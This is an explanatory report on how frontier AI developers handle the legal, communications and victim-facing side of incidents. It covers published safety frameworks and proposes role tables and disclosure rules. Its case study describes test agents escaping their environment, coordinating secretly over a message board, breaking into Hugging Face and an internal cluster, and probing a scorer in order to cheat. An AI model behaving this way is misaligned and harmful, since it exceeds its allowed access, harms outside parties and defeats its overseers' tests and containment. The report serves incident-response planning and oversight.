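# The non-technical side of frontier AI incident response

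## What an AI incident is and what a response has to do

AI incident response is the work a developer does after its AI system causes harm or acts outside the limits set for it. Engineers do the technical work of stopping the system, restoring an earlier version or repairing the fault. The rest falls mostly to lawyers, managers and communications staff, who have to preserve evidence, inform regulators, find the people and organisations the system affected, and deal with the press and other companies. Both kinds of work are demanding for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because their systems can now act for days without a person directing each step.

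There is no official list of frontier developers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief from an industry association, counts Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as frontier developers. Those six are the Forum's members, so the list leaves out any developer that has not joined, and it includes no Chinese company.

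### Incidents and near misses

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside the limits set for it. The definition covers a chatbot that causes harm while working exactly as its developer built it, and a model that reaches the internet from a closed test environment but does no harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, so the second example is also a near miss. Each law that requires reports defines its own narrower class of incident.

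Other bodies emphasise harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that sorts AI events in the news into "incidents" and "hazards". The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Data Sharing With Meta and Google* (2026) gives the lawsuit's allegation that use of ChatGPT led directly to breaches of privacy law as its reason for the "incident" label. No court had yet established that any such harm took place.

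AI developers have borrowed much of their practice from cybersecurity, which has an older definition of an incident. The main American reference is Special Publication 800-61 of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), revised for the third time in April 2025. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), as the revision is titled, takes its definition from federal law. An incident is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, endangers the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or of a computer system, or that breaks a law or a security policy. The definition also covers imminent danger, so it includes some near misses.

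An event is anything observable on a computer system, an adverse event is an event with a bad consequence, and an incident is an adverse event that meets criteria the organisation has set. The response starts only when somebody judges that an event meets those criteria and declares an incident. A warning that nobody recognises as an incident therefore gets no response, even if the organisation has a good plan.

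The Frontier Model Forum would exclude near misses from government reporting. It argues that broad definitions produce so many reports that regulators overlook the serious ones, and that early warnings are better shared voluntarily. The concern about regulators' attention is fair, though it comes from an association whose members would have to file the reports.

### The response cycle

NIST's previous guidance, from 2012, described incident response as a loop with four stages: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Containment means stopping an incident from spreading, which for an AI developer may involve halting a model or revoking its access to tools and networks. Eradication removes whatever an intruder has left behind and closes the way in. Recovery returns systems to normal operation.

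Nelson and colleagues replaced the loop because the conditions it was designed for no longer held. In 2012 incidents were relatively rare, and a separate team could usually deal with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months and involves people from across an organisation. The new model has six functions. Three are preparation: Govern sets policy and responsibilities, Identify establishes what the risks are, and Protect puts safeguards in place. The other three, Detect, Respond and Recover, make up the response. Lessons feed back into all six functions as soon as someone learns them, rather than at the end as in the old loop.

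In this model, reporting and communication form a category within the Respond function, next to analysis and containment. NIST gives all three "high" priority, its label for core response work in most organisations. The category covers four activities. Coordination means that the people and organisations with a role in the response keep each other up to date. Notification is the formal message to affected customers, employees, partners, regulators and others. Public communication includes answering the press. Information sharing is the usually voluntary exchange of knowledge about threats with other organisations.

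Non-technical staff also have a say in technical decisions. Responders sometimes want to leave an intruder active to watch what it does. Nelson and colleagues advise them to talk to the legal department first, because the delay gives the intruder time to reach other systems. Their guidance is also to treat the data responders collect as evidence, even when nobody expects a prosecution, and to end recovery with an after-action report on the incident, the response and the lessons.

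The Frontier Model Forum defines incident response more narrowly than NIST does, as containing, mitigating and recovering from an incident. It treats reporting and information sharing as separate tools with separate purposes. The two views are closer than they look, because the Forum is classifying policy instruments while NIST is describing the work inside one organisation. NIST's description is more useful to a developer in the middle of an incident, because engineers, regulators and victims all need facts in the same week, and the same few people hold them.

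Six non-technical functions follow from this. The developer has to preserve evidence, keeping logs, model outputs and records of its own decisions so that outsiders can trust them. It reports to the authorities named in law by the legal deadline. It notifies affected parties, meaning the people and organisations whose systems, data, health or interests the incident touched, whether or not they are customers. It also supports those parties while they recover, which has no real counterpart in NIST's guidance, where Recover concerns the organisation's own assets and operations. It tells the public what it knows and does not know. Finally, it coordinates with other AI companies, which may have the same weakness or information that helps explain the incident.

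### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps by using software tools. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards so that the result would show their full ability. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and a smaller part came from a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

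The test gave agents no direct internet access and no approved way to communicate. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves. Agents stuck on these tasks used a piece of shared software inside the test environment to post messages to each other, and then to reach the internet. Once online, they exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems in combination with login credentials that its users had left exposed.

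The best count of the agents is in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research. Tens of thousands of agents started the tests. Roughly 1,200 of them found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. These figures are approximate because the data missed a small part of the activity and the investigators had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, for much of the reading.

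OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. The agents ran their own code on 41 servers, gained full control of at least one machine, took credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They were inside the network for about two and a half days, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's summary of Hugging Face's account. Hugging Face dates the start of the whole campaign to 9 July, when the agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company, and used it to launch the attack. Most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions failed, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, according to the first public notice,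 its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

Discovery and disclosure took much longer than the attack:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, which it has also reported to law enforcement, without knowing who is behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the breach touched OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
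| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly admits that its models were responsible |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical timeline |
| 28 July | OpenAI discloses that the models also used four accounts on four other services |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish their analysis |

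The last two documents ran to 37 and 91 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). By then it was no longer the only such case. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) lists later disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google that their models had also broken into other organisations during security tests.

### How such an incident differs from an ordinary breach

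Cybersecurity guidance is mostly written from the victim's side. In all seven examples that Nelson and colleagues give, the reader is defending systems against an attacker. One recommendation covers attacks that come from an organisation's own machines. The organisation should have a channel for outsiders to report such attacks, and should take the reports seriously. In July 2026 nobody could make such a report about the attack on Hugging Face. The company wrote on 16 July that it did not know which model had powered the attack, or even whether it was a commercial model or one that anyone can download.

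When OpenAI read the news of the breach, it thought it might be a victim. While investigating its own alert, it found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had stored and, as routine cleanup, asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already done so because its intruder had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI says nothing had connected its alert to the breach until that exchange.

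When an AI incident starts at the developer, both the developer and the victim have to contain it. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, reported that Hugging Face shut down the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. That protected Hugging Face, but the agents kept running. They turned back to OpenAI's research network, where they gained administrator access to a cluster of machines on 19 July. OpenAI began to stop the tests that day, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model.

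The evidence was also split between the two companies. Hugging Face had a log of what the intruder did, but OpenAI had the agents' written reasoning, which was the best guide to why they did it. A developer in this position needs help from a company that may have a claim against it. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but the case was likely to raise questions of liability, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It was also unclear what would happen to the report to law enforcement.

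Hugging Face knew OpenAI as a customer, but other affected parties had no reason to expect any connection with an OpenAI test. They included the Modal customer whose application became a launchpad, the people whose leaked credentials the agents picked up, and the Australian government, whose Medicare statistics portal an OpenAI agent had entered in June. An ordinary breach notice goes to people on a customer list, but here the developer first has to work out from the agents' records who was affected.

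Understanding the cause may also take weeks, and the early signs can be mistaken for something else. OpenAI had several early signs. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. That same month, in unrelated research work, agents used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert; staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue. After an outage on 4 July, responders took the damaged software offline, revoked credentials and blocked the known weaknesses. Tests resumed on 7 July, and a day later the agents had a new message board and another way to reach the internet.

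The work in early July was competent as a repair, but the people leading it did not understand the message board, which colleagues had seen in use more than a month earlier. Under the Frontier Model Forum's scheme, those earlier sightings were precursor events, better suited to voluntary sharing than to a formal report. That may well be the right rule for regulators, but it would not have helped here, because the warning had not reached the right people within OpenAI.

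The explanation kept changing even after the admission. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken in to get the test's solutions. Five weeks later METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this. The Forum warns that short reporting deadlines lead to unreliable reports if they assume that the analysis of the cause is finished, and this case supports that warning. But a first notice can leave the cause open, as Hugging Face's did. Three days after the attack ended, the company listed the systems the intruder had reached, said that it could not identify the model, and told customers that it was still checking whether their data was affected.

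## What published emergency plans cover and leave out

Frontier developers do not usually publish their emergency plans. The closest thing most of them publish is a safety framework, which is a policy on severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies as of December 2025. If developers have neglected the non-technical side of incident response, these documents should show it.

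OpenAI has promised in writing to report incidents to the authorities when the law requires it, but it has made no such promise to the victims of an incident. Anthropic's voluntary policy has no incident procedure. The lack of a published promise is only weak evidence that a company has no plan, since OpenAI had an internal plan at least six months before it mentioned one in a framework.

### What five developers have put in writing

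OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the most detailed text compared here. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May 2026 to explain how the company meets its obligations under Californian and European law. Two of the 20 pages deal with incidents. OpenAI refers to an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which it has not published, and to a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents. Automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press can alert OpenAI to a possible incident. Staff then assess whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which internal teams need to know. Response teams contain it where necessary and establish its root cause, scope and impact.

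OpenAI's framework makes one firm commitment to anyone outside the company, which is to report legally reportable incidents to the authorities "within the required deadlines". Beyond that, OpenAI will consider whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable". In an incident like the one in July 2026, that phrase would have to cover the victims, the press and other AI developers. The response teams have to establish an incident's impact, so they will often learn who was harmed, but the framework includes no step for telling those people. It also doesn't cover preserving evidence for a court or helping anyone recover.

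OpenAI plans to take the facts for its report from "the investigation and remediation phase", but the investigation may not finish before the reporting deadline. Staff would then need a way to report before they know the cause. The framework does not describe one, though the internal plan may well do so.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has one policy that it adopted voluntarily and another that it wrote for regulators. The voluntary one is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Its eight governance measures include a senior officer responsible for the policy and a roughly annual outside check on whether the company followed it, but none deals with incidents. The closest is a channel for staff to report breaches of the policy. If a report proves correct and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic will notify its board and "may provide public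 notice".

Two other parts of the policy would be useful in an incident, although Anthropic wrote them for different reasons. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work, which investigators would want, and to have AI search them for security threats and for misbehaviour by staff or AI systems. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which has to mention noteworthy departures from its usual safeguards. Between reports, it has to publish an extra analysis when it has a model that is significantly riskier or more capable than those it has covered. An incident does not trigger an extra analysis, so under this policy alone the public might wait months to hear of one.

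Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, dated December 2025, which it wrote for California's law. According to Anthropic, this framework covers how the company will "respond to safety incidents". The Responsible Scaling Policy is narrower, and Anthropic leaves legal requirements that go beyond it to "separate documents". The compliance framework is therefore the right document to compare with OpenAI's governance framework. The table below uses the Responsible Scaling Policy instead, which may make Anthropic look less prepared than it is.

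The evidence for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI is a year old and comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI and regularly grades developers in its AI Safety Index. The institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists the framework versions then in force as Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, Meta's Frontier AI Framework 1.1 and xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025.

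In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute looked for a framework for reporting serious incidents at each company and recorded "No information found" for all five of these developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It also looked for commitments to warn a government about a dangerous model and found none from OpenAI, Meta or xAI. Google said it would "aim to share relevant information" with the authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, and if sharing the information would make frontier AI safer. Because the commitment depends on what a model is able to do, a break-in by a Google model would not by itself trigger it.

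In the table, a "named duty" is a commitment to act. A "vague intention" leaves the action to the developer's judgement, or ties it to something other than an incident. "None found" means the Institute searched and found nothing, though it may have missed a passage. "Not assessed" means the Institute reported no search for that function.

| Function | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (28 May 2026) | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (8 July 2026) | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (22 September 2025) | Meta, Frontier AI Framework 1.1 (14 July 2025) | xAI, Risk Management Framework (20 August 2025) |
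|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving evidence | Nothing | Vague intention | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| Reporting to authorities | Named duty | Nothing | Vague intention | None found | None found |
| Notifying those affected | Vague intention | Nothing | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| Helping those affected | Nothing | Nothing | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |
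| Informing the public | Vague intention | Vague intention | None found | None found | None found |
| Coordinating with other developers | Vague intention | Nothing | None found | None found | None found |

The table covers only the commitments in the frameworks, and some developers do more. Four of the five, all except xAI, are part of an agreement to share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI published eight reports on malicious use of its models between February 2024 and October 2025, and Anthropic published two in 2025. Those reports are useful to the public, but they describe what other people did with the models. A company has much less to lose by describing a customer's misconduct than its own failure, so developers that publish these reports may not be as open about their own failures.

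### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The Institute's finding on OpenAI no longer holds, because the governance framework OpenAI published six months later includes an incident process and a duty to report. New law seems the most likely reason, since OpenAI presents the document as a way to meet legal requirements and keeps its older Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond them.

Anthropic's voluntary policy has moved the other way. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, committed the company to "developing internal safety procedures for incident scenarios". The Institute also found a promise to notify a US government body if a model needed more than the second of Anthropic's levels of protection. Version 3.4 contains neither commitment. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its changelog describes the rewrite as comprehensive and links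 to a separate summary. The changelog alone doesn't show whether Anthropic abandoned these commitments, fulfilled them or moved them elsewhere.

In a June 2026 legislative proposal, Anthropic (2026) asked that large developers be required to report critical safety incidents to government. The requirement would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic would presumably qualify. It wants a law that also binds its competitors, which is consistent with its wider argument that one company's restraint does little good if others carry on.

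### How the frameworks score

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues published a broader assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, for the nonprofit SaferAI. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 scores comes with the passages that support it, the reasoning behind it and a suggestion for improvement.

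Of the twelve developers, Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. An imaginary company that matched the best developer on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so most developers could score much higher by adopting each other's practices. The gap between this imaginary company and the median was widest in governance, where the scores were 75 and 20 per cent. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

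The 65 criteria cover identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the whole process. Escalation procedures are only one of them, so a company's total score is weak evidence of how it would handle an incident. The benchmark comes from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos and others, and Campos also co-wrote the assessment, so the benchmark is partly the assessors' own. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and that a written commitment may not match what a company does. All the scores predate OpenAI's governance framework and version 3 of Anthropic's policy.

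Most of the companies assessed used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including a pause in development, and it was often unclear who had the final say. Outsiders therefore cannot predict what a company will do or show afterwards that it broke its word. Under OpenAI's incident section, written after the assessment appeared, staff also remedy incidents "as appropriate", contain them "if necessary" and may review the response "if needed".

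A developer has good reason to want to decide when to tell a victim and how much to say. Nobody can list in advance everyone an AI agent might harm, and an early notice could reveal a weakness that engineers have not yet fixed. It is harder to see why a developer would need the freedom not to tell the victim at all.

### A fuller plan from 2023

Many of the steps missing from the frameworks have been in print for as long as the frameworks have. Anthropic released the first version of its policy on 19 September 2023. Eleven days later the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), which proposes an incident response process for frontier AI models that turn out to be dangerous after release.

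A deployment correction is a restriction that a developer places on a model already in use. It can block certain users, limit how often people can query the model, remove a capability, forbid a type of use or shut the model down. These are technical measures, but O'Brien and colleagues surrounded them with other work, in four stages adapted from cybersecurity:

- In preparation, the developer decides who has authority to act, shares good practice with regulators and other companies, and agrees with customers what they will fall back on if the service stops.
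- In monitoring, it gathers information about the model from many sources and passes worrying cases to the people who can make decisions.
- In execution, it restricts the model, alerts regulators, notifies customers and puts the fallback systems into operation.
- In follow-up, it repairs the model, restores the service and reviews how the response went, with help from outsiders if other companies' models are likely to have the same problem.

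They illustrated the process with an invented case. A company raises the number of requests that users can send its model each hour, which makes autonomous agents practical and popular. Journalists then discover that political forces have used such agents in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government, and it emerges that other agents have been stealing trade secrets about American computer chips. The company's security team learns of this from the press and calls an emergency meeting. Following a plan prepared for this situation, the company restores the old limit, with exemptions for customers such as emergency services. It notifies customers by email and through its online portal. Staff contact safety-critical customers who have no exemption to discuss alternatives, and inform government agencies and industry partners.

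The list of people to contact is long and sensible, but it omits the victims. Nobody at the company contacts the government under attack or the chip firms that lost their secrets. The fallback systems are for customers who lose access to the model, not for people the model has harmed. O'Brien and colleagues were thinking about the side effects of restricting a product, so it made sense to focus on customers. Still, the case shows how easily a careful plan can omit affected parties that have no contract with the developer.

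Developers' published plans have since included part of the process. OpenAI's governance framework covers detection, triage, investigation, a possible review and reports to regulators, but not the notices to customers or the fallback arrangements. There is no sign that OpenAI took any of this from the 2023 proposal, and it could equally have come from the ordinary cybersecurity practice that O'Brien and colleagues drew on. The Responsible Scaling Policy has no comparable sequence.

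O'Brien and colleagues limited their proposal to models that people use through an interface the developer controls, so even a company that adopted all of it would have had a gap in its emergency plan in July 2026. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face incident had no customers to notify and no public service to restrict.

They also foresaw why companies might hesitate to act. A developer that restricts its model could damage its reputation, lose revenue, face a lawsuit, and lose customers to a less careful competitor. They therefore wanted policymakers, standards bodies and developers to agree on a common approach, with secure communication channels.

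Specialists still regarded incident response planning as unfinished in 2026. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts identified and ranked the most valuable projects in AI security. They ranked "incident response frameworks and playbooks" third for cost-effectiveness and systems for sharing information about incidents second for importance. The panel was small and judged the needs of the whole field, so its ranking does not show what any one company already had. It does suggest that no shared plan had won general acceptance.

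### Additions after the Hugging Face incident

The early changes OpenAI announced after July 2026 were almost entirely technical. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August, groups the new safeguards under three headings: securing research environments, monitoring the models' written reasoning, and research on alignment, which means making models act as their developers intend. The company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). At the same time, it was preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework.

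The emphasis is understandable, because better isolation would protect future victims more than a better letter afterwards. But the incident also exposed communication failures within OpenAI, which isolation does not fix.

On 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines on the evidence it wants before any frontier training run continues. The guidelines have sections on technical safeguards, operations and investigating incidents in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. By making investigations part of that argument, OpenAI gives its staff a reason to find out what went wrong before they resume work. This directly helps the people deciding whether to continue training. OpenAI described the guidelines as early and said it was working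 on a framework to codify them.

OpenAI published the fullest statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on 18 November. It sets out safeguards for research, use within the company and release to the public. Most are technical, including isolated environments, blocking systems and monitoring. Training takes place without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

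The document is not purely technical, since it also has a section headed "Incident Response and Disclosure". The corresponding announcement in August had no such heading. The news coverage nevertheless focused on the 35-second halt time. A halt time is easy to state and test, and OpenAI could set equally precise targets for its other work, such as the number of hours between identifying a victim and contacting them.

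The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, added voluntary commitments of a different kind. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. On 3 December the White House said that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, so the accord covers all five developers in the table. Minimum standards for the six companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

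Safety teams and auditors are organisational measures that could help indirectly. An auditor can ask to see an unpublished incident plan and check whether anyone has practised it. Whether auditors will do so depends on the standards, which were still to come in early December. Neither measure entitles affected parties to anything from the developer.

### Plans that developers do not publish

Developers can reasonably answer the charge of neglect by pointing out that they wrote these frameworks to decide when a model is safe enough to train or release, not to run an emergency. On this view, a notification procedure belongs in a different document. The stated purpose of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is to track and prepare for new capabilities that could cause severe harm. Anthropic writes that it wants to keep its policy focused on its most central measures against catastrophe,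 rather than "expand it to address every obligation we face".

The reply is convincing for those two policies, but less so for OpenAI's governance framework, in which the company set out to describe its incident response. The framework covers how OpenAI detects, investigates and reports an incident, but has a single clause on contact with anyone other than the authorities.

Developers can also say that their real plans are internal. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no published reporting framework at OpenAI, but it also had the company's answers to a survey. In them, OpenAI said that it had formal incident response plans, including protocols specific to AI safety, with response leads and staff on call. It described close coordination between its technical, legal, communications and policy teams. It also said that it had used its ability to withdraw a model worldwide after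 an update made GPT-4o, one of its chatbot models, too flattering. If these answers were accurate, it would have been wrong to conclude from OpenAI's framework at the time that the company had no plan.

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave the Institute an even more specific account. It reported a documented emergency plan with a named commander and a round-the-clock duty roster, at least one live drill in the past year, and a protocol for reaching government agencies within 24 hours. These survey answers are self-reported and don't establish whether the plan would work. They show that a developer can disclose the outline of a plan without revealing anything an attacker could use.

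The law may even encourage companies to write less. Stelling and colleagues point out that California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises to notify every victim within two days risks a fine the first time it misses the deadline. It would be safer to promise only to consider whether outreach is "advisable", since that promise is almost impossible to break. Cautious lawyers could therefore write something like OpenAI's text even at a company with excellent internal procedures.

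A developer has security reasons to keep its alert thresholds, internal contacts and containment methods private, but those reasons do not apply to a statement that it will tell people when its system has broken into their computers. If the developer leaves that statement out of its published plan, outsiders have nothing to hold it to, whatever its internal plan contains. A small firm that finds an AI agent in its network would not know what to expect from the developer.

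OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows that a company can do both less and more than its published framework says. OpenAI's governance framework lists employees who raise concerns as one way to detect an incident, but the staff warning of late May, from about the time the framework was published, did not reach the team that needed it. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents on the day it made the connection, though the framework did not require it to.

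## Assigning decisions and rehearsing them before an incident

OpenAI had an internal response plan and staff on call before its agents began to misbehave in May 2026. In August, it acknowledged that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the Hugging Face incident. A plan works only if the people named in it know which decisions are theirs, and they are unlikely to work that out during an incident.

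### Who decides what

In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, has a short checklist for this. Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, lists nine topics that an AI incident policy should address:

1. who takes part in the response
2. who makes decisions during an incident
3. how to triage incidents
4. how to reproduce and verify them
5. when to keep watching a system and when to intervene
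6. how to record who has handled the affected systems and data
7. how to communicate during and after the incident
8. who is accountable for the response
9. who revises the policy over time

The second topic, who makes decisions, is easy to confuse with the eighth, who is accountable. The decision-maker may be an on-call engineer, while the accountable person is an executive who has to explain afterwards whether the plan worked.

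In-Q-Tel analysed 169 AI incidents that the media reported between 1988 and 2021, and found that 95 per cent involved no attacker. Those cases predate today's agents, so the proportion may have changed. Still, a company that calls only its security team, which is trained mostly to deal with attackers, may be calling the wrong people.

The checklist has no separate entry for the people an incident harms. A developer needs a contact for affected parties who finds them, tells them what happened and brings their questions back to the response team. This role should be separate from communications and legal, because the communications team looks after the company's reputation and the lawyers act for the company.

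Cybersecurity teams usually put one person in command. Microsoft recommends the same for AI incidents, and notes that this person doesn't have to be the deepest technical expert in the room. The incident lead has to combine what the experts report and make a decision. One workable division of authority for a frontier developer would be:

| Role | Decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|
| Incident lead | Severity level, who joins the response, when to stop the affected system | A named executive, in writing |
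| Legal lead | Which laws apply, what staff must keep, how to word admissions | The incident lead, on timing only, and never past a legal deadline |
| Communications lead | What to tell staff and the press, and who speaks | The incident lead |
| Affected-party contact | Who receives a notice and how to reach them | The named executive, for a limited time and with written reasons |

The named executive should not be responsible for the release date of the model involved, because they would then have to weigh strangers' losses against their own deadline.

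Each role also needs a deputy who can act without permission if the lead doesn't answer within, say, 15 minutes. The three alerts in OpenAI's technical report all came on weekends (27 June, 5 July and 19 July 2026). Long incidents are another reason for deputies, because exhausted people make worse decisions, as Microsoft warns.

Stopping a system should require less authority than restarting it. If anyone on call can stop a run but only a senior person can restart it, a junior engineer's mistake wastes some computing time, whereas a mistaken restart could let agents back onto the internet. OpenAI has moved towards such a rule. For its most severe alerts, it now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

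Microsoft argues that an unnecessary escalation does little harm, while a late one can do a lot. That is true of a phone call but less true of halting a large training run, and staff who worry about the expense of a halt may hesitate to raise the alarm at all. Separating the decision to escalate from the decision to halt helps, because an engineer can then wake the incident lead without having to argue for a shutdown.

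OpenAI's technical report also lists the decisions for which the company will name an owner in incidents where a model acts against its developer's intentions. They include isolating systems, approving their restoration and "coordinating affected-party notifications where appropriate". The list covers victims more clearly than the May governance framework did, though OpenAI still has to decide what "appropriate" means.

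*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes that technical experts establish what happened and how sure they are, and that accountable government officials decide how to respond. Xiyue separates these roles because a developer has the best access to the evidence but also strong commercial and political reasons to settle early on a convenient explanation. Xiyue describes the idea as early-stage, and few governments could supply such officials within a day. A developer can adopt part of it immediately by having researchers write down their findings before the incident lead chooses a response, and by recording who made each decision and why.

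### Severity levels

A severity level determines who has to join the response and how fast. Cybersecurity teams have traditionally classified incidents by damage to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data. Microsoft considers that too narrow for AI, where severity depends more on who is affected and how. For example, wrong medical information is more serious than a wrong answer to a trivia question, even if the same model produced both.

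The following scale uses only facts that responders can have in the first hours:

| Level | Facts that are enough | Who must join | First outside contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An AI system breaks a rule within its test environment | On-call engineer, owner of the test | None |
| 2 | It gets round a security barrier, reaches the internet or exchanges messages with other agents without permission | Incident lead, security staff, alignment staff | None until staff have checked where it went, within 24 hours |
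| 3 | It has probably touched an outsider's systems, data or credentials, or harmed someone | All four leads | Preliminary notice within 24 hours |
| 4 | The harm is spreading, or threatens lives or essential services | All four leads, chief executive | Immediate call to those at risk and to emergency authorities |

OpenAI is developing similar triggers. Its examples are unauthorised coordination between agents, circumvention of other organisations' security controls and attempts to get round boundaries.

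On this scale, the unauthorised internet access that an OpenAI team saw in late May would have been level 2, as would the alert of 27 June, when responders found that agents were using a message board and moving through the network from it. The incident lead would have heard of the message board twice before the outage of 4 July. It is easier to fit a scale to a past incident than to a future one, which may have early signs that nobody has listed. A developer should therefore let staff raise the level on judgement alone and require a reason only for lowering it.

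### A disclosure threshold that does not wait for the cause

A disclosure threshold is the point at which a developer has to tell someone outside the company about an incident. Waiting until the cause is known is a bad rule for AI incidents, even though a mistaken notice can frighten its recipient and embarrass its sender. According to Brennen, it can take weeks to understand why an AI system failed. Microsoft adds that investigators may never isolate a single defect, because training data, later adjustments to the model and the user's input can together produce the behaviour. A threshold that depends on the cause also rewards a slow investigation, because the company does not have to disclose anything until it finishes.

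On 20 July OpenAI had good evidence of a connection with Hugging Face, but it did not have a settled explanation until much later. After its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, Hugging Face confirmed that its own investigation had also found the agents' outside storage account and the address of an OpenAI server. None of this explained why the agents had broken in. If OpenAI had needed to know the cause, it would have had to wait weeks or rely on its first explanation, which it later revised.

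A threshold that works on preliminary facts could read:

> We send a preliminary notice within 24 hours of finding a log entry, a file or an outside report that gives us reasonable grounds to believe that one of our AI systems (a) entered or changed someone else's system without permission, (b) obtained or used someone else's private data or credentials, or (c) contributed to serious harm to a person. We do not need to know the cause, the full extent of the harm or which model was responsible. The notice separates what we have observed from what we infer, and gives the time of our next message. The legal lead may change the wording but may not delay the notice. The named executive may delay it once, by up to 24 hours, if sending it would increase the danger to the recipient or others, and must record the reason.

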